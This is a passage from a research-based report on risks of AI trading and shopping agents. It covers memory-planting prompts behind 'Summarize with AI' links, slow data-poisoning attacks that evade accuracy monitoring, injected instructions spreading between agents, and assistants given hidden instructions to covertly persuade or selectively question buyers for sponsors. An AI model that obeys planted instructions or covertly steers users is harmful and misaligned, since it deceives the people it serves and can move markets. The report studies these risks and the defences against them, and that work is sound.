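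A favoured name or a persuasive description helps only if the agent sees the product. In a small test, Chu and Hou added a search step that showed the agent only the five products closest in meaning to the request. The known brand was never among them, so its share of recommendations fell from 100 percent to zero.

### Promotion through an assistant's memory

Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts meant to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. They came from 31 genuine businesses, in links sent by email. The businesses were in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security software.

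Many of the links sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A click opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts added whole passages of advertising. Free software for making such buttons is available online, which helps explain why so many unrelated companies used the same method.

Microsoft counted attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories but did not report how many memories changed or how many purchases followed. The results varied between assistants and over time, and some earlier examples no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. A user who suspects a planted recommendation can read the saved memories, or repeat the request with memory switched off and see whether the answer changes.

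### Favour towards the agent's own provider

The company that runs an assistant can write its instructions, so it doesn't need to plant anything to influence its answers. Chu and Hou report that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, labelled and placed below the ordinary answers. OpenAI states that advertising does not influence those answers, but users can't check this directly because the provider's instructions are usually hidden.

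In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 participants shopped for an e-book using either an AI assistant or a search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and in some versions the assistant had hidden instructions to persuade people to choose them. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), active persuasion led people to choose sponsored books much more often than prominent placement in search results did.

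It is less clear that the buyers were worse off. When participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, those who had been persuaded were not significantly more likely to take the money. But $1 is a small sum, so participants who were mildly disappointed may still have kept their books.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines how a provider could also steer a purchase through the questions its assistant asks. If a sponsor's headphones are waterproof but have a short battery life, the assistant might ask whether the buyer runs in the rain and never mention batteries. It could do this without saying anything false. The study used simulated shoppers, so it can't show how often real buyers would be misled.

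A model might also favour its maker without being told to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word-association tests to measure how strongly models link themselves with positive words. Such links don't necessarily affect decisions. The paper notes that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't consistently favour men when selecting candidates for those jobs. A more direct test would be to offer the agent two identical subscriptions, one under its maker's name and the other under a competitor's, and then swap the names.

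## Market change, retraining and slow poisoning

An agent trained on accurate and balanced data can still behave erratically if the market stops resembling the one it learned from. Owners usually respond by retraining the agent on newer data, which keeps it current but also lets anyone who can influence that data change the agent gradually.

### Two kinds of market change

After a change in inputs, the agent meets situations that were rare in its training data, although each situation still leads to the same outcomes as before. For example, a forecaster trained in calm years, when shares seldom moved more than 1 percent a day, might learn that small falls tend to reverse. After a 6 percent fall, it would then expect a rebound and buy. If falls that large usually follow serious news and have always tended to continue, the forecaster had almost no examples from which to learn this.

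When a market changes, the same inputs can lead to a different outcome. Strong employment figures often raise share prices when inflation is low, because investors expect higher profits. When inflation is high, the same figures can lower prices, because investors expect the central bank to raise interest rates. If inflation then rose, an agent trained in low-inflation years would buy on news that can make prices fall.

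A change in inputs alters p(x), how often each input x occurs, but not p(y | x), the chance of outcome y given that input. A change in the relation alters p(y | x). After a change in inputs, the old records are still correct, and the agent only needs more examples of the new situations. After a change in the relation, the old records are misleading, and keeping them slows the agent's adjustment.

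### Why historical tests flatter an agent

An agent can also perform worse than expected on its first day of live trading, even if the market has not changed, because the historical test overstated its performance.

Survivorship bias arises when historical data omits companies that failed. Suppose the share prices of 100 companies halve in a crisis. Over the next year, 70 of the stocks gain 30 percent and the other 30 become worthless because the companies go bankrupt. An investor who bought equal amounts of all 100 after the crash would have lost 9 percent. Data that covers only the surviving companies shows a gain of 30 percent, so an agent trained on it learns to buy after a crash. The distortion is usually much smaller. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite estimates of 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year from research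 on mutual funds.

Look-ahead bias arises when a test uses information that nobody had at the time. Testing a strategy from 2010 onwards on today's members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, introduces both look-ahead bias and survivorship bias. The list leaves out companies that collapsed and includes companies that joined because their shares rose. Tests of language-model traders often use even narrower lists. One well-known design, TradingAgents, was tested on three stocks for three months, and another, FinMem, on five stocks for six months. Popular choices include Tesla and Amazon, which became famous because their shares rose.

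A language model's training data may also include the outcomes of the test period, and choosing stocks carefully can't remove this form of look-ahead bias.

### Language-model traders after the training cut-off

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' performance on Nasdaq-100 companies from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose by about 13 to 14 percent in both periods, but after the cut-off the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower and their Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by more than half.

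The paper says returns collapsed to a "statistical zero", but a 72 percent fall still leaves a gain. Comparing only two periods also can't separate the effect of memory from luck, since two markets that rise equally may not be equally easy to trade.

A quiz by Li, Zeng and colleagues gives better evidence of memory. They put about 2,000 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about the markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Answers within 1 percent of the actual price got full marks, and those within 3 percent got half. Average scores ranged from 85 percent on prices to 93 percent on how shares reacted to particular events.

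The researchers also altered what the agents read, for example by deleting an earnings report or replacing the price series with a random one. The agents' predictions stayed the same 69 to 82 percent of the time. Li, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to memorised outcomes, but an agent that always predicted a rise would never change its prediction, even if it had memorised nothing.

Fine-tuning on past markets made the problem worse. It raised two small open models' accuracy from 52 to 72 percent and from 55 to 77 percent on a period that the fine-tuning data covered, but their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

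Li, Kim and colleagues addressed the narrow choice of stocks and dates with FINSABER, a testing system that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the exchange. FinMem's published gain on Tesla over six months was 61.8 percent. When they reran the same months, the gain was 19.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o, though both still beat holding Tesla. Over two decades and a wider set of stocks, FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, did worse than buying and holding.

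| Strategy | Annual return, randomly chosen stocks | Sharpe ratio, randomly chosen stocks | Sharpe ratio, rising years | Sharpe ratio, falling years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. The evidence for falling markets is limited, because a year counted as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20 percent, and 2008 appears to be the only one that did. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buy and hold (14.0 against 9.9 percent a year) with smaller price swings, but its Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). These figures are averages over many tests, so a few very large gains may have raised FinAgent's average return.

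FINSABER does not compare performance before and after GPT-4o's training cut-off. Almost all of its test period came before that cut-off, so the training data may have included many of the outcomes, yet the agents still did worse than buy and hold. Memorization can therefore inflate a result and still leave it poor. Newer models have the same problem, because a later cut-off lengthens the period whose outcomes they may have memorized.

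### When an agent's trades change its own data

As described earlier, an agent's purchases can raise the price and so seem to confirm the signal that prompted them. Whether repeated retraining then settles down depends on how strongly the agent influences the market. In a simple case:

new forecast = s + k × old forecast

Here s is the price rise that would follow the signal if the agent did nothing, and k is the extra rise its trading causes for each point of forecast. A negative k means the agent's trading uses up the opportunity, for instance because it buys so early that little of the rise remains to be measured. The table starts with a forecast trained before the agent began trading, with s at 1 percent.

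| k | Forecast at first and after each of three retrainings | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings more and more widely |

When k is 0.5, the final forecast of 2 percent is exactly right, because prices now rise 2 percent after the signal. But the agent's own buying causes half of that rise, and the agent can't profit from that half because its selling pushes the price back down. An owner who checked only forecast accuracy would miss this problem.

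Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative" and give share-price forecasts as one example. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ ties the model firmly to the best fit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data changes. For a single forecast fitted by least squares, γ/β equals 1, which is why the forecasts in the table settle only when k lies between −1 and 1.

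Without such conditions, there may be no stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A market version would be an agent so large that its own trading eliminates every rise it predicts, so that prices go up only when it predicts they won't. k is close to zero for a small customer's account, but it could be much higher for a large fund in a rarely traded share or for thousands of agents that run the same model.

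Strong feedback need not be fatal. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty δ on large forecasts, which changes the rule to:

new forecast = (s + k × old forecast) / (1 + δ)

The forecast settles whenever the absolute value of k is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can stabilize it for any fixed amount of feedback. With k at 1.2 and δ at 1, the forecast no longer grows without limit. It settles at 1.25, which has the right sign but is still the wrong size.

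Hardt also shows how to recover the true signal from three successive models. In the first row of the table, the forecast rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25. The second change is half the first, so k is 0.5, and s is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1, or 1 percent. The calculation assumes that s and k stay constant, so if the market changes for other reasons between retrainings, the ratio no longer gives k. Real traders also take time to react to an agent. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) analyses this case by letting the response depend on the market's current state as well as on the model.

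These results cover only the agent's effect on its own data. If someone always buys after the signal, regardless of the agent's forecast, their trades add to s, and retraining settles on that false signal as readily as on a true one.

### Why quick learning is easy to poison

A running average is the simplest way to follow a changing market. An agent might use one to estimate a share's normal price or trading volume. The update has the same form as the simple reinforcement learner's, with a as the learning rate:

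new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × new observation

If someone supplies n false observations in a row, each off by an amount d, the average moves by

d × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The same formula describes how the average catches up after a true change of size d.

| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Error after ten false observations | 0.40d | 0.10d |
| Observations needed to close 90% of the gap after a true change | 45 | 230 |

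Lowering a from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the damage done by ten false observations to a quarter of what it was, but the agent then takes five times as long to detect a real change in the market, and no value of a improves both figures.

A low a gives less protection than it appears to in the table, because the error also takes longer to fade. Each false observation adds a total error of d over all later periods, whatever the value of a. A low a spreads that total over more periods, which helps an agent that acts only when its estimate crosses a threshold but does little for one whose losses grow in proportion to its error.

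The effect of false observations also depends on when they arrive. With a at 0.05, ten false observations just before a decision shift the average by 0.40d, but only 0.04d of that shift remains after 45 genuine ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) presents attacks that exploit the order of the data, including one that alters a run of consecutive examples and does most of its damage to the models trained soon afterwards.

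An agent that rejects prices too far from its own running average can still be misled gradually. If it rejects any price more than $1 from the average, an attacker who supplies every observation can keep each one exactly $1 above it. When each new observation has a weight a of 0.05, the average rises 5 cents each time and is $5 too high after 100 observations. Once the average is more than $1 above the true price, the agent starts rejecting any honest observations that arrive.

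### Experiments on gradual poisoning

The closest experiment in finance comes from *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), which studied banks that regularly retrain their fraud detectors on recent transactions. A simulated thief controls some customers' accounts, studies how those customers spend, and makes transfers that resemble their normal behaviour. Before each transfer, the thief tests it on a copy of the detector that the thief has built, and lowers the amount if the copy flags it. When the bank's detector accepts a transfer, the bank records it as legitimate, and the thief waits for the bank to retrain the detector on it before stealing more.

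Slow poisoning differs from altering a fixed file of past records because the attacker learns in each round what the current model accepts. Paladini and colleagues used real transfers from an Italian bank and added artificial frauds against 30 customers. When the attacker had limited knowledge of the detector, the bank caught the attack 55 to 91 percent of the time, but often too late. Average thefts ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, and some attacks lasted a couple of months. These amounts include money the attacker could have stolen without changing the detector, so they overstate the effect of the poisoning.

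Slow poisoning can also stay hidden until a sudden failure. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, trained an image classifier that kept learning from new batches of 100 pictures. A single poisoned batch cut its accuracy from 83 to 72 percent. In the slow version, they slightly altered each of 1,000 batches, both to keep accuracy normal and to make the classifier more sensitive to one particular later batch of unaltered pictures. Accuracy was still 82 percent when that batch arrived, and one update on it cut accuracy to 28 percent.

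A trading firm that inspected only the data from the day of such a failure would find nothing false. Monitoring accuracy would not have helped either, because accuracy stayed normal throughout the slow phase. But Pang and colleagues gave the attacker the model's current weights and the later batch in advance, and few outsiders could get either from a trading firm.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) found that, at least in simpler settings, an attacker can alter each record as it arrives, without knowing future records, and still come close to the optimal attack.

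The sharpest growth in error comes from a much weaker experiment. In *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Zhan, Zhang and Zhou (2024) added five false points to a small neural network's training data in each round. They report an "attack result" of 0 percent after one round, 0.21 percent after five, 0.73 percent after ten and 30 percent after fifteen. Zeng and colleagues present these figures as misclassification rates and suggest that the method would also work against credit and fraud models.

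The original paper gives little support for that. It used 200 artificial points with two features each, and no financial data. It had only 100 points for checking the trained network, so a misclassification rate would have to be a whole-number percentage, and 0.21 percent must measure something else. Each update also consisted entirely of false points, whereas a market agent would usually receive honest data alongside them.

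Poisoned updates can also erase what a model learned earlier. Developers sometimes limit this loss by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for older tasks. A high penalty preserves old knowledge but slows new learning, much as a low a does in the running average. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, attacked image classifiers that use such methods. They altered a small share of the newest data, for example 1 percent, so that training on it made the classifier forget an earlier task while other tasks seemed unaffected. A similar attack during a calm year might erase what a trading agent had learned about crashes without anyone noticing, but this appears to be untested.

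### Telling a real change from a staged one

When a share rises from $50 to $52 and stays there for ten days, investors may have revalued the company, or someone may have bought enough shares to hold the price up. Bayes' rule describes how much the prices can tell an agent about which it was:

odds of a real change, given the prices = odds beforehand × P(prices | real) / P(prices | staged)

Suppose 19 out of 20 such rises are real, so the odds that a rise is real start at 19 to 1. If staged buying produces the same prices as real buying, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. A better model can't change those odds, and neither can more days of prices while the attacker keeps buying. An attacker who knows which patterns the agent treats as suspicious can also avoid them.

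Waiting helps if the attacker runs out of money or sells, because a staged rise will then probably reverse, although some real rises reverse too. Like a low value of a in the running average, waiting also makes the agent react late to every real change.

Other evidence is harder for an attacker to fake. If higher fuel margins explain a rise in a refinery's share price, other refineries' shares should rise too, and an attacker would have to pay to move them all. This check fails for news that affects only one company. Company accounts and shipping records can also show whether the business has changed. An exchange can see whether one account did most of the buying, but ordinary price feeds don't include the buyers' identities.

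A firm has better evidence about its own influence on prices, because it knows when it traded. It can ignore a randomly chosen tenth of its signals and compare the price changes. If prices rise by 2 percent after the signals it trades on and by 1 percent after those it ignores, its own buying accounts for about half of the rise. Somebody else's manipulation could still account for the remaining 1 percent.

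## From one false report to a market-wide fall

One agent that sells on a false report barely moves a large company's share price, but several hundred selling the same share within a few minutes can cause a crash. Although a firm can test how far its own trades move a price, it can't tell how many other firms' agents are making the same mistake.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

Suppose each of 100 traders misjudges a share's value by about $1, some too high and others too low. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the average estimate is off by only about 10 cents. The errors cancel less if the traders tend to be wrong in the same direction. For n agents whose errors each have variance s², with correlation c between any two of them:

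variance of the average error = s² × (1/n + c × (1 − 1/n))

Squaring the sum of the errors gives n terms that pair an agent with itself, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) terms that pair two different agents, each averaging c × s². Dividing the total by n² gives the formula. As n grows, 1/n approaches zero and the variance approaches c × s², so adding agents cannot bring it below that. The table shows the typical error of the average when each agent's own error is about $1.

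| Agents | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.32 | $0.44 | $0.74 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.33 | $0.71 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.32 | $0.71 |

When the correlation c is 0.5, even 10,000 agents are no more accurate together than two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were together only as accurate as about 1.4 independent ones, which by this formula implies a correlation of nearly 0.7.

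Trading agents can make the same errors because they share models, instructions or sources. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, 12 of which had published results with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, although several have since added newer models. All 15 read price histories and 14 read news. People who build agents at home also tend to rely on the same few free data feeds.

Using models from different companies removes only part of the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's error into a part shared with agents from the same model family, a part shared with every agent that reads the same information, and a part of its own. If these parts have variances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the errors of two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two agents from different families have a correlation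 of 0.2. If a false report raises the variance of the information part from 0.2 to 2, the correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.71, so mixing families does little to reduce the correlation.

Ross and colleagues also gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. With this much correlation, averaging the responses of even a very large number of models would remove only about half of a single model's variance. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs share the same seven models, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent observations. The scenarios also included price trends and analysts' views, so some of the correlation may reflect sensible responses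 to the same facts.

### Three false reports that moved markets

On August 25, 2000, a false press release announced that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment, had resigned and that the company was under investigation. The share price fell by about 60 percent, and the company lost $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. The price recovered most of the loss that day, after a trading halt. Few trading programs read news at the time, so people probably did most of the selling, though automatic stop-loss orders may have added to it.

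On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1 percent in about three minutes, a loss of $136 billion, and recovered within minutes of the denial. Wang and Saxena attribute the fall to automated systems that traded before anyone checked the report. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but we can't tell from it how many programs reacted to the tweet and how many to the falling price.

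On April 7, 2025, posts on X falsely claimed that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and CNBC and Reuters repeated the claim. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7 percent that morning, rose to a gain of 3.4 percent, then fell back after a denial. The rise and reversal took roughly half an hour. Algorithms could trade on the headline within a fraction of a second, but human traders also had time to react, and it is unclear how much of the trading each group did. Two days later, the government did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

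### How 15 trading agents would handle a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* introduces FARSIGHT, a system for rating trading agents. Wang and Saxena started with 127 papers and kept 15 that described a complete agent. Two people used a checklist to rate each design on nine measures. Four measures cover early warning, fast reaction, limiting losses and recovery in a crash. The other five cover false market information, injected instructions, misuse of tools, planted memories and the harm a compromised agent could do to others.

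No design got full marks on any of the four crash measures, and 12 of the 15 got no credit on at least one. No paper described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model, and no design both recorded where news came from and required a second source. On the attack measures, 9 of 75 ratings were full marks, all for designs that lacked the vulnerable part, such as a long-term memory that could hold false information.

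These ratings describe papers rather than running products, and a control missing from a paper may still exist in the system. Wang and Saxena therefore also checked the seven designs with published code. The code's ratings matched the papers' in 39 of 63 cases and were higher in most of the others. But QuantAgent's code lacked the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper described. None of the seven programs enforced a loss or position limit outside the model, but none could send an order to a broker either. Anyone who wanted to trade with one would have to add that part and could add limits with it.

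### Measuring what the models do

To find out what harm the missing controls might do, Wang and Saxena first tested three small, recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price change over the previous five minutes, the stock, and whether the position was new or already down 3 percent. Half of the 108 situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model responded to every situation three times.

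DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the false report, and Luna sold in 77 percent of them. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes: the Emulex release, the Associated Press tweet, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug maker Eli Lilly. All three models sold everything in response to the Emulex release, which the researchers had rewritten to name another company. In response to the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90 percent of the time, but Luna almost always held and usually answered that the news needed confirmation.

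Gemini's response to the Associated Press tweet depended on whether the text named Barack Obama. When it did, Gemini sold 28 percent of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold 96 percent of the time. A test on famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look better at judging news than it is.

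### From decisions to a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena then built a market in one share with a constant true value of $100, and ran it for a simulated hour at a time. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as the others sell:

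fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, implies a price fall of $2.50. The fall in the simulation was 2.6 percent. A larger program, modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and lowers the price by 9.2 percent.

Each simulated agent holds 300 shares and follows the choices measured for one of the models. It decides once every four minutes, because TradingAgents, the most popular of the 15 designs, takes at least that long, and the agents' decision times are staggered. A group of 400 holds 120,000 shares, as many as the ten-minute program sells, but after the false report the agents sell nearly all of them in four minutes. That rate, about 470 shares a second, should lower the price by almost $6. The price fell further, to an average low of 9.6 percent below true value, probably because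 the orders arrive in blocks of 300 and each share sold moves the price more when the market is volatile.

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5 percent below true value. When the agents followed DeepSeek's choices, the false report caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents followed. The price recovered within minutes, but in runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost 5.2 percent of their holdings because the agents sold near the bottom. An attacker who had bet on a fall could profit without breaking into any agent.

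Agents can also worsen a crash that started elsewhere. The larger selling program lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents, which sold as their losses grew. The effect depends heavily on the model. With 400 Gemini agents the price fell 10.8 percent, and Luna agents didn't deepen the crash because they never sold on price alone.

### Halting, selling and pausing

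The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False report | Ten-minute selling program | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt after a sharp fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
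| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

Requiring a second source stops the false report completely because the simulation was set up so that no second source would repeat it. The tariff headline of 2025 would have passed such a check, since two major news organisations carried it. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in at least 88 percent of runs. The check also has no effect on agents that react to prices.

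The automatic halt stops agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without input from the language model. It worked against all three shocks, but it occasionally raises false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it halted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' trades moved the price more.

The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. The more familiar stop-loss order sells the shares at that point instead. In the simulation, a stop-loss at the same 3 percent threshold turned 400 of 450 shocks into falls of more than half the price. A halted agent adds no further selling, so the value traders have time to respond. A forced sale lowers the price, which takes other agents past their thresholds and forces them to sell too. One sale of 300 shares lowers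 the simulated price by at least 12 cents. If each sale pushes more than one other agent over its threshold, each round of sales is larger than the last. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price would fall by about $48 before any value trader could respond.

Halting looks especially good here because the share's true value never changes, so the price always recovers and holding always beats selling near the bottom. Wang and Saxena also tested accurate bad news that cut the true value by 8 percent. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, while the halt and the limits kept it within 0.1 percent of it. But the true value did not change again after the news. If a company is heading for bankruptcy, a shareholder could lose much more by holding than by selling at a 3 percent loss.

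The exchange pause is modeled on the one U.S. exchanges apply to large stocks. It keeps the price within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes and stops trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 false-report runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

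Wang and Saxena changed the assumptions one at a time. The table gives the share of runs in which the false report caused a crash, mostly with DeepSeek's choices.

| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes, on its own schedule | 0% | 13% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
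| The report reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Five sets of instructions, such as "value investor" | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |

Timing mattered most. Agents on different schedules spread out their sales, and it took 600 of them to make a crash almost certain. Mixing models barely helped because all three models sold in response to this report. Faster models made a price-driven crash worse. When DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute, the 2010-style crash deepened to 35.9 percent because they could sell again before the market had absorbed the first sales.

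The researchers did not test several of the milder assumptions together, although real agents probably differ in their schedules, order sizes and instructions at once. A smaller test does support their findings. In it, Luna made each decision live, with prices that its own sales had already moved, and the market crashed about as often.

Market depth is a bigger problem for applying the result to large companies. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while the average Robinhood agent account held less than $1,700 in total, according to the company's figures. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, equal to about 18 percent of the money in all Robinhood agent accounts. A crash of this kind seems much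 more plausible for a small company whose shares many agents own.

The simulated agents also don't talk to one another. In designs where they do, a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent. If ten agents read each message and each has a 10.7 percent chance of obeying the instruction and passing it on, one compromised agent leads to 1.07 others on average, so the instruction can keep spreading. Wang and Saxena take the 10.7 percent from a test that measured only whether Claude Opus 4.6 followed a planted instruction, so the chance that it would also pass one on is probably lower.

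### Do language-model traders follow the crowd?

Experiments on herding seem to contradict one another, partly because researchers use the word for different things. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, use it for investors who ignore their own information and copy others. They repeated, with four language models, an experiment in which 32 finance professionals each received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models followed their own hint in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They set their hint aside to trade on others' actions in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people, and in those cases the models usually traded against the crowd. Guidance on maximising profit could make the models herd when herding was profitable, though they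 still tended to avoid it.

This is good evidence against copying, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't rule out the crash in the FARSIGHT simulation, where no agent copies another. Hansen and Lee gave each participant a separate hint, but agents with the same news feed all receive the same false report. An agent that trusts its own information is then just as likely to sell at the same time as the rest.

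Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with language-model agents, a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents received roughly accurate information about the share's value, prices followed that value more closely as more agents joined. The researchers then showed every agent the same eight comments each round, claiming that the share was worth much less than the figures suggested. In a market of only agents, the pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may come from the agents following that instruction.

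Other results vary with the design of the market. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually kept prices near true value in a setting where people tend to create bubbles. The models' portfolios also ended up more alike than people's. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that agents expected recent price moves to continue, and that the agents' markets reproduced patterns from classic bubble experiments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with such agents will form a bubble. In a stress test by Apte (2026), which Wang and Saxena cite, giving agents the same instructions made their actions more alike.

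Following a trend can also look safe to the agent's owner while it harms the market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* considers an agent that sells a fixed fraction of its full position after each bad period. If the fraction is a tenth, the agent's heavy losses can last at most ten periods in a row, because by then it has sold everything. But the more agents follow this rule, the longer market stress lasts on average.

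Large groups of similar agents already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 customer-funded accounts that traded small, speculative cryptocurrencies for three weeks in early 2026. It also covers a second group of several hundred agents built on a related design.

### What supervisors expect

The Bank of England has been the most outspoken central bank on this risk. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was already running simulations and planned to test for herding that could deepen a selloff. In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI "could amplify volatility", according to Banking Exchange's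 *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading.

In November, the committee that oversees Britain's financial stability assessed what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). One member, Jonathan Hall, also warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

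Other authorities have raised the same concern. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, has warned that common models and data could make institutions act alike (cited in Wang and Saxena). In June 2026, Democrats on a U.S. House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading by AI agents at brokers. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is using a simulated market to study what makes language-model traders act alike (BIS's *Project Logos*).

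There are good reasons to doubt that the danger is large today. Retail agents control little money, the models Hansen and Lee tested copied others less than professionals did, and prices largely recovered within a day after the Emulex and Associated Press hoaxes. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls correlated trading a plausible risk and treats simulations as a source of hypotheses rather than forecasts. But brokers have begun to let agents trade without approval of each order, which removes one of the delays that now spread out their trades.

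Real trading records could settle much of this. One established measure compares how often a group of investors trades on the same side of a share with how often they would do so by chance. Brokers that register agents separately have the records to calculate it, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied such a measure to agents in live trading.

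## Protecting a learning agent from bad market data

A firm can control what its own agent learns from, what it reads and which orders it can place, but it can't stop other agents from selling on a false report. None of these controls catches everything, and most also discard accurate data or slow the agent down.

### Checking data before training

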